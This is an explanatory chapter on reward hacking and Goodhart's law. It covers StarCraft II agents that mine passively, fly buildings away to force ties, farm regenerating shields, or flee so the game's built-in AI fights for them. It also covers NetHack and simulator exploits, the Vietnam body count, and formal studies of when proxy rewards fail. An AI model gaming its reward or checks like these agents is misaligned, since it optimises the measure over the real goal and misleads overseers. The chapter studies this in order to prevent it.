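In most air combat studies, the designers choose both the reward and the definition of success. StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, defines victory itself. Players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and they win by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. The game also keeps a separate score, so researchers can train agents on either victory or the score and check them against the other.

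### A score that ignores the enemy's losses

At DeepMind and Blizzard, the maker of *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released software for training agents on the game. Human players see their score only at the end of a game, but the software reports it throughout, so the change at each step can serve as a reward. The score adds up a player's unspent resources, completed upgrades, and current units and buildings, including those under construction.

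| Event | Effect on the player's score |
|---|---|
| Gathering 100 resources | +100 |
| Spending 100 resources on a soldier | 0 |
| Losing that soldier | −100 |
| Destroying an enemy soldier worth 100 | 0 |

Human players gather resources to fight, so a high score is a reasonable sign of strength among them. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that the score correlates "to some extent" with winning, but that the result of the game is "the real reward that we care about".

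When used as a reward, the score gives an agent little reason to attack. Suppose a player could win in the 12th minute but would lose soldiers worth 800 points. If the player instead leaves a harmless opponent alone and gathers 1,000 resources a minute until a 30-minute limit, the score rises by 18,000. A dogfight reward that gives more points for tracking an opponent than for killing it creates the same incentive to stall.

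### Mining without fighting and escaping defeat

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with either the score or the result as the reward, where the result was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The agents played against the easiest level of the game's built-in AI, which follows handwritten rules, and a game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. They tried three neural network designs, with 100 training runs for each method and 600 million steps per run. No agent learned to win a game.

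Most agents trained on the score let their first workers go on mining and built nothing else. Building more workers would have raised the score further, since they would have gathered more resources. In a separate exercise that rewarded only gathering, just one of the network designs learned to build extra workers, and its best agent averaged 3,978 points against an expert player's 7,566. The agents therefore mined passively both because the score did not favour fighting and because they were poor at maximising it. A new worker adds nothing to the score until it has gathered something, while a stray command that pulls a worker off its job loses points almost at once.

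The most successful agent trained on game results played the Terran side, whose buildings can fly, and learned to avoid losing by moving them out of the enemy's reach. The easy AI then had trouble destroying them all before time ran out.

Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable. A tie is better than a loss, and the reward still favoured winning over both, so the agent had found a partial improvement rather than a fault in how the reward ranked results. But a result-based reward can discourage fighting. An agent that can always force a tie should attack only if it would win more than half the time. Scoring a tie as a loss would remove this incentive to avoid fighting, but it would also have left the only progress these agents made unrewarded.

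No agent won a game in the 2017 experiments, so they cannot show which reward produces more victories. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes stronger agents whose score and win rate did not always rise together, especially against weak opponents. The researchers noted that an agent raising its score may miss its best chance to attack the enemy base. Rewarding only wins and losses worked well against weak opponents but relatively poorly at the seventh of ten difficulty levels, where a hand-designed reward did better.

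The agents did fight when the reward depended directly on it. In one of the 2017 exercises, nine marines faced four creatures called roaches. The agent gained 10 points for each roach killed and lost 1 point for each marine killed. Killing all four roaches brought reinforcements for the marines and four more roaches. The best agents averaged about 100 points, compared with 41 for a novice and 215 for the expert.

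### Damaging the same shield twice

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, left out the economy and built a benchmark of 14 small battles. A separate agent controls each allied unit and sees only its surroundings, while the built-in AI controls the enemy. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The usual reward is shaped. According to *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is

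$$R=\text{damage dealt}+10\times\text{kills}+200\times[\text{win}].$$

Some enemies have shields that recover when nobody attacks them. Agents that could have finished off a shielded enemy instead repeatedly let its shield recover and damaged it again. Samvelyan described this behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour.

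Suppose there are five enemies, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shields. If no shields recover, a victory earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win. Each time a shield recovers fully, the agents can earn another 50 points by removing it. Doing this five times earns as much as all the kills and the win together, and the agents can still earn those points afterwards if they finish in time. A team that does this can still win every game, so win rate, the benchmark's main evaluation measure, might not reveal the problem.

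Dharna and colleagues report that the developers patched the exploit, but do not say how. The patch may not have completely removed the incentive. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter substitute for the benchmark, notes that the rescaled total reward can still exceed its intended maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate.

### Letting the game's own AI fight

The second failure happened without reward shaping. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first such experiments, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which Foerster called "pretty competent", then took over the units and fought, and the agents collected the reward for its success.

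A rough calculation shows why training would favour this. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a team that loses every battle averages −1. If the built-in AI wins half of its battles against an equal army, a team that leaves the area averages 0. Leaving is also far easier to learn than coordinating several units under fire.

A held-out win rate would not have exposed the problem, because the wins were real. The researchers wanted the agents themselves to win the battles, so a suitable check would be the share of each battle in which the agents' own commands controlled the units.

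The developers changed the behaviour at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. The ordinary game also gives idle units a milder form of this help by making them shoot back when attacked. In the published benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for allied units so that agents would have to discover tactics themselves.

Both accounts come from people who built the benchmark, so they are good evidence that the failures occurred, but they include no win rates or numbers of runs. Dharna and colleagues' collection cannot show how common such failures are, because they looked for surprising cases, as Lehman and colleagues did.

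### Faults of reward and faults of environment

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is faulty, and an agent earns it through behaviour that the rules allow but the designers do not want. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but an agent exploits a bug or a missing constraint in the training environment. They put shield farming in the first group and leaving the combat area in the second.

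Dharna and colleagues call leaving the area an environment fault because the developers fixed it by changing the environment. They would have called it a reward fault if the developers had instead penalised agents whenever the built-in AI took over. The label therefore depends on which fix the developers chose. Another test is whether the behaviour would still earn reward in a simulator that worked as intended. Shield farming is a reward fault by this test, because shields are supposed to recover. Leaving the area is still an environment fault, because the built-in AI was never supposed to fight for the agents. Feldt's overflow, which gave perfect scores to destructive aircraft landings, is also an environment fault.

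The collection's other game examples include both kinds. In a 2021 competition based on NetHack, a dungeon game, the agents' score rewarded killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters instead of working towards the game's goal, which is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it. They fought too much because their score, like that of the StarCraft agents that fought too little, measured something that usually accompanies success. This is a fault in the reward, although agents reach the final goal too rarely to learn from a reward for that alone.

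In a hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders picked up a wall and ran behind it forever across an endless playing field. The researchers enclosed the field and added a penalty for leaving it, so the case fits both groups.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found a clearer fault in the environment when they trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent scored highly by moving in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, a weakness the real game doesn't have. Testing in the real game gives a separate score, not used in training, that can reveal this kind of fault, but a simulator of future combat usually has no such check.

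A flaw in a simulator can also go unnoticed until a stronger learner exploits it. Another NetHack agent was recorded as reaching a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented result, without leaving the first level. It used a trick that earlier methods had never found. It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters change appearance at random, and the software recorded a success when a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

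### Agents that learned to win

DeepMind's later agent, AlphaStar, trained mainly to win, but it did not learn from wins and losses alone. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate human games, as they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. During reinforcement learning, it lost reward for straying from human-like play and sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. Its opponents included "exploiter" agents trained to find its weaknesses. The final versions ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

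A smaller experiment on one map shows how much the human data mattered. The Elo scale here gives 0 to a player that never acts:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Agent trained without human data | 149 |
| Easiest built-in AI | 418 |
| Strongest built-in AI that does not cheat | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
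| The same, with a reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The two additions are proxies, since playing like a person is not the same as winning. They helped because they kept the search near behaviour already known to work. AlphaStar played anonymously, so its public ranking does not measure how it would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

By 2026, AI systems could write winning StarCraft programs without human games to imitate. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents an empty file and access to the game, then tested the finished programs on 16 unseen combinations of map and random seed. Three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of their games against the strongest level of the built-in AI, which cheats. The best program also won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. But programs that Astra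 developed against the strongest non-cheating level won at most one game in six against the top level.

One of the coding agents investigated a game that its program had won only after using 46,824 of the 48,000 time steps allowed. It found that the program's army had lost track of the enemy's buildings and was wandering. After the agent added a systematic search of the map, the program won the same scenario in 67% less time. A reward for winning would have scored both games the same.

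### From a game to a military simulator

In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted StarCraft II to simulate a brigade-sized attack across a dry riverbed. They replaced the game's built-in score with one based on territory and losses. The agent gained 10 points for crossing the riverbed and lost 10 for retreating, so it could not build up points by going back and forth. It also gained 10 for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own.

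In 100 test battles, the agent earned slightly more reward on average and lost fewer units than a person who had played ten battles. This shows that the agent had learned the exercise, but it is weaker evidence of good command, because both measures came from the reward and the agent was compared with only one person.

The reward also gives no net penalty for an even exchange of units. An agent that gives up three units to destroy four gains 10 points, however much the commander values the three. Goecks and colleagues warn that trained agents will sacrifice units for a higher final reward, and that a penalty for losses is hard to balance against the other goals.

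In early experiments, an agent drove armoured vehicles over terrain meant to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues write that researchers often find such exploits only when they examine the trained agent's behaviour, and suggest using reinforcement learning to look for faults in simulators. A commercial game helps researchers study this kind of failure because it runs quickly and its rules are clear enough for them to recognise a violation.

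The modified StarCraft game is a poor source of evidence about which tactics would work in war. The researchers turned its science-fiction units into tanks, infantry and artillery by changing their symbols, speeds and weapon ranges. They had to estimate damage and health, and chose values that would make the battle challenging for both sides. An agent's casualty figures therefore depend partly on a decision about game balance. Most units also had only one weapon, unlike those in a real company.

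The team ran the same scenario in OpSim, a simulator built for military planning. A learned commander lost an average of 0.4 units while the enemy lost 8.4. A commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 while the enemy lost 5.4. The learned commander fought only with its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and kept vulnerable units out of the battle. The tactic is plausible, and OpSim's more realistic model makes the result more relevant than a StarCraft score. But the reward was based on the same loss counts used to judge the result, and the agent was trained and tested in OpSim, so the tests could not reveal an error in how OpSim calculates losses.

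## The body count in Vietnam and other military targets

A simulator such as OpSim calculates casualties by formula, but American soldiers in the Vietnam War had to count the enemy dead themselves after fighting, and their superiors judged them by the totals they reported. This body count is the best-known military case of a measure that became a target. The pressure for high counts changed how some units fought. Even accurate counts would have misled commanders about the war, though critics mostly complain that the numbers were false.

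### Why commanders counted the dead

Allied commanders in Normandy in 1944 could judge their progress by the ground they captured. South Vietnam had no front line, as Daddis explains in *No Sure Victory* (2009), so holding ground there did not mean success. After American troops swept an area and left, the southern insurgents, the Viet Cong, could return.

General William Westmoreland took over the American command, MACV, in 1964. He pursued attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the Viet Cong and North Vietnam could replace them. If *S* is the enemy's strength, *N* the new soldiers who join in a month and *L* the month's losses, then

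$$S_{t+1}=S_t+N_t-L_t.$$

Planners called the moment when losses overtook replacements the crossover point. The body count was meant to provide the estimate of *L* they needed to tell whether they had reached it, according to *In Retrospect* by McNamara and VanDemark. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, pressed hard for statistics.

For every 100 known dead, MACV added 28 more enemy losses, and later 35, to account for wounded men who would die or be permanently disabled, as Moïse reports in *The War in Numbers*. At the later rate, each invented body added 1.35 enemy losses to the total. MACV's rules also allowed units to count any dead man of fighting age, while women and others had to be known to have carried arms. As the rule was worded, a unit could report honestly and still count an unarmed farmer as an enemy soldier.

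### From judging the war to judging officers

Officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months, and winning over a district took much longer. Askonas (2017) argues in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that the body count was the one number a commander could reliably raise in that time. When McNamara visited one division in October 1966, he expressed displeasure that its count was lower than another unit's. According to Moïse, an officer who did not report high counts hurt his chances of promotion.

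The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest for its platoons called "Best of the Pack", which Daddis describes. It worked much like a designed reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each "possible body count" | +10 |
| Each captured weapon of the kind that needs a crew | +100 |
| Each captured tactical radio | +200 |
| Each American soldier killed | −500 |

A platoon needed 50 bodies to offset the penalty for one of its own dead. After a battle in Phuoc Long province, a brigade commander in another division congratulated a battalion on killing 97 North Vietnamese soldiers for the loss of 8 Americans. Under the contest's rules, that battle would have scored −3,030, leaving aside captured equipment, and a platoon that met no enemy would have scored higher. The heavy penalty gave platoons a reason to avoid fights in which they might lose men, but no reason to be careful about whom they counted,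 because an extra "possible" body added ten points at no risk.

General Frederick Weyand, who also commanded the 25th Division, said he did not know its body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot", HistoryNet reports. The contest may have taken place under another commander, or Weyand's subordinates may have competed while he took no interest.

### How far the numbers were false

In late 1965, just after the siege of Major Charles Beckwith's camp at Pleiku ended, MACV's chief of staff demanded a count of the enemy dead. Beckwith refused to give one until his men had gone outside the camp's perimeter. By the time he reported forty dead, officials in Saigon had announced a figure five times as large. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that when he had no figure, callers told him to make one up.

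Analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office thought body counts were inflated because overstating enemy losses carried no penalty, while a low figure could lead to sharp questions about American casualties. Their own estimates of enemy killed were 29% below MACV's for 1966 and 34% below for 1967. They could not tell how much of the gap came from double-counting, lies or counting dead civilians as enemy.

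Two reviews of the same 70 captured documents reached different conclusions about the 1966 body count. One study found that the count agreed with the documents to within 1.8%. Systems Analysis concluded that the count was at least 30% too high, as Mueller (1980) recounts in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had worked on operations analysis at MACV, put the question to the generals. In 1974 he sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and he published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). According to Jones, of the US Army War College, 64% replied. Their answers on the body count were:

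| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Often inflated | 61% |
| Accurate within reason | 26% |
| Too low, even after MACV's additions | 3% |
| Other or no answer | 10% |

One general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". Mueller points out that the survey's answer choices overlap, since a general could believe that the count was often inflated but still roughly accurate. The survey is good evidence that senior officers distrusted the reports, but it cannot measure how wrong the numbers were.

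In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported dead. Survivors can carry off weapons, so the ratio alone proves little, but the Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

### A total can be right when the reports are wrong

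Historians disagree about how many Communist soldiers died in the whole war. The official American figure was 950,765 killed from 1965 to 1974. Mueller considers that far too high and suggests 500,000 to 600,000. Askonas thinks MACV's figures were off by no more than 15 or 20%. Moïse accepts that units exaggerated wildly, but argues that overall losses may not have been overstated, because fewer than half of the deaths happened where Americans could count them. Bombing, artillery and disease caused many of the others.

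The dispute is partly about which deaths to include. Vietnam's defence ministry has reported 849,018 military dead between 1955 and 1975, about a third of them outside combat. That total is 11% below the American figure, and the combat deaths alone are about 40% below it, though the American figure covers a different period. The total is the relevant number for the attrition equation, because a soldier who dies of malaria on the way south is as much a loss as one who dies under fire.

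A correct total body count doesn't help in judging individual officers. Suppose two battalions each kill 100 enemy soldiers and find 40 bodies, but one reports 40 dead and the other reports 160. The total of 200 is correct, but the second battalion looks four times as effective as the first, even though they fought equally well.

### What an accurate count would have missed

MACV reported 57,000 enemy deaths in the first half of 1966. That June, Charles Mohr of *The New York Times* wrote, "Statistically, the war has been won several times already." Yet MACV's August estimate of enemy strength, 282,000, was 52,000 higher than its January figure. Some of that growth may have been older units that analysts had only just discovered. Even so, losses *L* were large and strength *S* was not falling.

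American units also had limited control over *L*. One Army report found that the enemy started 88% of the fighting, and Systems Analysis found that enemy losses were heavy only when the enemy chose to stand and fight. A low count could also mean that a unit was succeeding. When Colonel Donald Siebert's brigade had a low count, he reviewed his tactics and intelligence to find out what was wrong. He concluded that his battalions were doing their job of protecting the area and that the enemy was avoiding them.

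Attrition was also based on the assumption that enough losses would break the enemy's will. Mueller estimates that the Communist side lost 2.5 to 3% of its pre-war population in battle, about twice Japan's share in the Second World War. Very few countries had accepted such losses since 1816. He concludes that the American expectation was wrong but reasonable given this history. Daddis is harsher on MACV, faulting its officers for treating a unit's effectiveness in battle as progress in the war. Both judgements can be right, because even a reasonable expectation needs testing, and the body count could not show whether losses were breaking the enemy's will.

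The losses did have some effect. Moïse writes that the offensives of early 1968 seriously weakened the Communist forces, and that the South Vietnamese government regained more ground later that year than it had lost. The body count had some value, but no one could tell from it whether or when losses would bring the war closer to an end.

### The check that became another target

Successful attrition should have reduced enemy strength, so estimates of that strength were the obvious check on the body count. In 1967 MACV's intelligence officers concluded that they had been seriously undercounting guerrillas, militia and political workers. Westmoreland blocked the higher figures because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

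MACV then removed the militias and political workers from the total. Between September and October 1967 the published strength fell from 295,840 to 235,852, even though the figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen. The command's intelligence chief had already told his officers that the combat strength figure "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that this reflected the truth.

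The pressure soon affected the figures for North Vietnamese regular troops, which had been among the more reliable. At the end of January 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, MACV listed 55,744 of them in the South. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501, so the original estimate had missed about 40% of the troops. Moïse thinks an honest figure might have led people to take warnings of an offensive more seriously.

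### How targets changed the fighting

Besides false reports, Daddis describes harm to villages, where pressure for high counts encouraged heavy use of artillery and bombing. The firepower destroyed homes, created refugees and helped the Viet Cong recruit. Victor Krulak, a Marine general, warned McNamara that killing guerrillas while devastating friendly areas could do more harm than good. One of Kinnard's generals wrote of American deaths, "I shudder to think how many of our soldiers were killed" on body-counting missions, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

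It is hard to say how much of this the body count caused. The Army already favoured aggressive tactics and firepower, and Westmoreland had chosen to destroy the enemy's main units before turning to the villages. Commanders might have fought much the same way without it. The count rewarded that approach and gave officers little reason to abandon it.

A smaller case from the coast shows more clearly how a measure can fail without false reports. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong. The evidence is one South Vietnamese naval officer's memoir, which Moïse cites, so the size of the shift is unknown. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this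 is a causal failure, because the patrols increased the number of searches in a way that did not lead to more smugglers.

Better auditing could have reduced the false body counts. It would have done nothing for the coastal patrols, whose searches were real.

### The case for counting something

McNamara never gave up the principle that "things you can count, you ought to count", and he held that loss of life is one of them in a war of attrition. He agreed that honour and beauty cannot be measured, and conceded that the body count reports were often misleading. General William DePuy, who commanded the 1st Infantry Division, called the body count a gruesome way of accounting but saw no other way to track progress.

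The social researcher Daniel Yankelovich took the opposing view in 1971 and named the mistake the McNamara fallacy. People first measure whatever is easy to measure. They then ignore what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary value, later assume it is unimportant, and finally assume it does not exist. On this account the mistake lies in the later steps, but McNamara's defence addresses only the first.

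The label fits MACV imperfectly. Askonas counts more than 180 measures that reached the command, and says that nobody could make sense of them without a clearer strategy. In *Embracing the Fog of War*, Connable (2012) examined assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan and questioned whether any centralised, quantitative system can cope with the unpredictability of counterinsurgency.

Some officers proposed different signs. At a 1966 symposium, Major Robert Osborn suggested watching whether villagers warned soldiers about mines on the road. An officer could still lie about such warnings, but he could not produce more of them by firing more shells. But headquarters wanted national totals, and the warnings would have been difficult to add up across a country.

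### Grading the hamlets

In autumn 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a better way to measure control of the countryside, which suggests that he cared about more than what was easy to count. The resulting Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. Every month, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A (best) to E (worst) on eighteen indicators. These covered security, such as Viet Cong military and political activity, and development, such as health, education and the economy. A computer combined the grades into an overall rating, and hamlets plainly under Viet Cong control had a separate category.

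The shares below come from Moïse's figures. Categories A to C meant reasonably secure government control.

| Date | Hamlets rated | A to C | Viet Cong control |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 40% | 33% |
| January 1968 | 11,846 | 45% | 32% |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 40% | 35% |
| January 1969 | 11,347 | 60% | 25% |
| January 1970 | 11,340 | 81% | 5% |

The ratings fell after the Tet Offensive, so the system could record setbacks. The body count rose in those months because the attackers suffered very heavy losses while they gained territory. The table leaves out unrated hamlets, which numbered 1,668 in January 1969. If all of them had been insecure, the A-to-C share for that month would have been 53% instead of 60%, still well above the share a year earlier.

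The 1970 figure made the situation look better than it was. Fewer than 4% of hamlets were in category A, because the government had chosen to establish thin control over many hamlets before strengthening it anywhere. That policy scores well on a measure that counts hamlets above a threshold, although Moïse does not say that the measure prompted it.

Advisers had the same kind of incentive as battalion commanders. One lieutenant lowered his hamlets' security grades after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, and several colonels summoned him to explain. After a similar experience, another officer said it might be "a long time in hell" before he downgraded another hamlet. Each adviser covered 37 hamlets on average, and few spoke Vietnamese, so they often depended on what local officials told them.

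An early review found less inflation than these stories suggest. In a study for the Army, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues visited forty district teams and compared the advisers' ratings with those of villagers, hamlet chiefs and their own analysts. They judged the system reasonably reliable for security trends but were less sure about development. They found no evidence that advisers inflated their ratings or that ratings rose during an adviser's tour.

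Pool and colleagues made clear that the study tested whether observers agreed, not whether they were right. It could not have detected a bias that villagers, chiefs and analysts all shared. Nor can the accounts of a few angry colonels show how common the pressure was. Moïse, writing decades later, thinks careerism did push the ratings up, but that they were probably still more realistic than the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength. Pool and colleagues wanted the Army to grade advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, and to let them change a rating without justifying it to their superiors. These changes would have weakened the incentive to inflate ratings while keeping the rating system in use.

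### Officers and learning programs

Schwarzkopf and his fellow officers could raise the count without changing anything on the battlefield, because they supplied the number themselves. An agent in a dogfight simulator normally cannot do this, because the simulator calculates its score. A false score requires a software fault, such as the overflow in Feldt's search that gave perfect marks to destructive aircraft landings without any intent to deceive.

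Officers also had reasons to act other than the body count. Siebert could decide that his brigade was doing the right thing despite a low count. An agent that learns only from its reward has no separate standard for judging its actions, so a designer has to notice when the reward is misleading.

Askonas applies Goodhart's law to the body count and argues that it would have stayed useful if MACV could have collected it in complete secrecy. Officers who did not know about the count would have had no motive to inflate it. Secrecy helps much less with a learning program, which can adapt to a hidden measure if the results are used to train or select it. Ofria's evolving programs adapted to a separate test because its results determined which of them survived.

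Promotion could have affected the Army in a similar way. If superiors promote the commanders with the highest body counts, the habits that produced those counts spread, even among officers who never think about the number. Ewell rose to a higher command after Speedy Express, but one case does not show how often high counts led to promotion.

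## Controlled experiments on when a proxy reward stops working

The Vietnam War can't be rerun with a different metric, and few studies of combat agents measure the true objective separately from the reward. Researchers in other areas avoid these problems by building tasks with two known rewards. They label one the true reward, train an agent on the other, and track both.

### What a safe proxy would require

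Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the agent could follow two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

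A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy but makes the result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

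Safe proxies become much rarer once the agent can act at random. Suppose the options in a dogfight have these made-up values:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and kill | 1 | 1 |
| Follow without shooting | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Flee | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks attacking, following and fleeing correctly. But an agent that attacks in 60% of fights and flees in the rest averages 0.6 on both scales, which is higher than the true value of following but lower than its proxy value. Only a proxy value of exactly 0.5 for following would rule out every reversal of this kind.

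Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Considering only policies that score near the top doesn't help. A finite list of policies does allow a useful unhackable proxy, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected that theorem. The list must be varied enough, because with only two policies a proxy can only match the true ranking, reverse it or give both the same value. The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that exploit an inaccurate model of their environment, where even a finite list offers no guarantee. This is discouraging for air combat, where agents nearly always train in simulators.

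By this definition, almost any practical combat reward is hackable. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because a learner may never come across the harmful pair of policies.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser definition that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If trained pilots were the base policy, an agent that raised its angle score but fought worse than the pilots would be hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxies avoid hacking under this definition.

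A strong correlation between proxy and true value under the base policy does not prevent the proxy from failing when it is maximised. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a text generator produces two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between true value and proxy score is about 0.88. A generator that maximises the proxy always gives the rare answer, which lowers the average true value from 0.74 to 0.40.

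### How often performance rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this kind of reversal happens. They used four families of environment small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip over, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment they drew two random rewards and set a random selection of the values to zero. The first, *R*<sub>0</sub>, served as the true reward. Ten proxies then mixed the two in different proportions:

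$$R_t=(1-t)R_0+tR_1.$$

When *t* is near 0, the proxy is almost the true reward. When *t* is near 1, it has little to do with it.

The researchers varied the optimisation pressure in two ways. One method adds a bonus for acting unpredictably and then shrinks it. The other makes the agent choose better actions more often, with a setting that ranges from choosing at random to always taking the best action. Both methods gave nearly the same results.

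In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, true performance peaked and then fell as optimization pressure increased. The drop tended to be larger for proxies further from the true reward, while the number of states made no detectable difference. The 19.3% comes from random rewards in small environments without an adapting opponent, so it is not an estimate of how often a designed combat reward will fail. The other 80.7% were not all successes, because true performance can also level off well below its best possible value.

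### Why the curve turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These weighted frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

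Training moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the point reaches a side of the solid and has to slide along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the proxy and the true reward are 40° apart and each has length 1. At first, the point moves in the proxy's direction, and each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy and 0.77 to the true reward. The point then meets a flat side that turns it 60° from the proxy's direction, away from the true reward. Each further unit adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.17 from the true reward.

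Something similar could happen in a dogfight. As an agent learns to get behind its opponent, it spends more time there and gets more kills. Once it gets there as fast as its aircraft allows, it can spend more time behind the opponent only by delaying the shot.

### When to stop training

If designers know that the two directions are at most θ apart, they can stop before any drop. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at the first policy π<sub>i</sub> for which

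$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_{\text{proxy}}\rVert.$$

Here η is the list of frequencies, so the left side is the proxy gained per unit of movement. The length on the right leaves out any part of the proxy that cannot change the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping. In the example above, the threshold is sin 40°, or 0.64. The gain per unit drops from 1 to 0.5 at the flat side, so training stops there. (The printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

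The rule guarantees that no true reward within the angle θ of the proxy has started to fall. If the gain per unit of movement only shrinks during training, the chosen policy also has the best worst-case result of any policy along the path. The guarantee does not hold if the real angle is larger than θ. Estimating θ requires some access to the true objective, such as expert judgements of a sample of fights. Designers must also estimate how often successive policies visit each state, which takes a lot of computation and is imprecise in a large simulator. In self-play, the shape of the solid changes as the opponent changes, so an estimate made against one set of opponents may not hold for the next.

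The rule prevented a drop in every test but gave up a lot of performance. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff grids. The median loss in the random environments was about 0.1%, so most of the loss there came from a minority of cases. The losses come from planning for the worst case. If the true reward in the example lay 40° on the other side of the proxy, sliding along the flat side would add 0.94 per unit, but the rule would still stop.

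### Stronger agents and the same faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a blood glucose simulator and the Atari plane game Riverraid. They kept the rewards fixed and made the agents more capable. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents' neural networks grew, and for four of those it fell suddenly.

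In one traffic task, the true reward penalised long commutes and the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks slowed the motorway traffic a little to let a car merge. Larger ones stopped the merging car on the slip road, which kept the average speed high because most cars were on the motorway, but left that car's passengers stuck. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

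Other improvements also lowered the true reward. Finer control of acceleration did so while leaving the proxy about the same, and longer training in the plane game first raised the true reward and then reduced it. A combat reward that had worked for years could likewise fail after a network upgrade, finer controls or longer training. The proxy and true reward were positively correlated in nearly all of these tasks, so checking the correlation beforehand would have wrongly suggested that the proxy was safe to train on.

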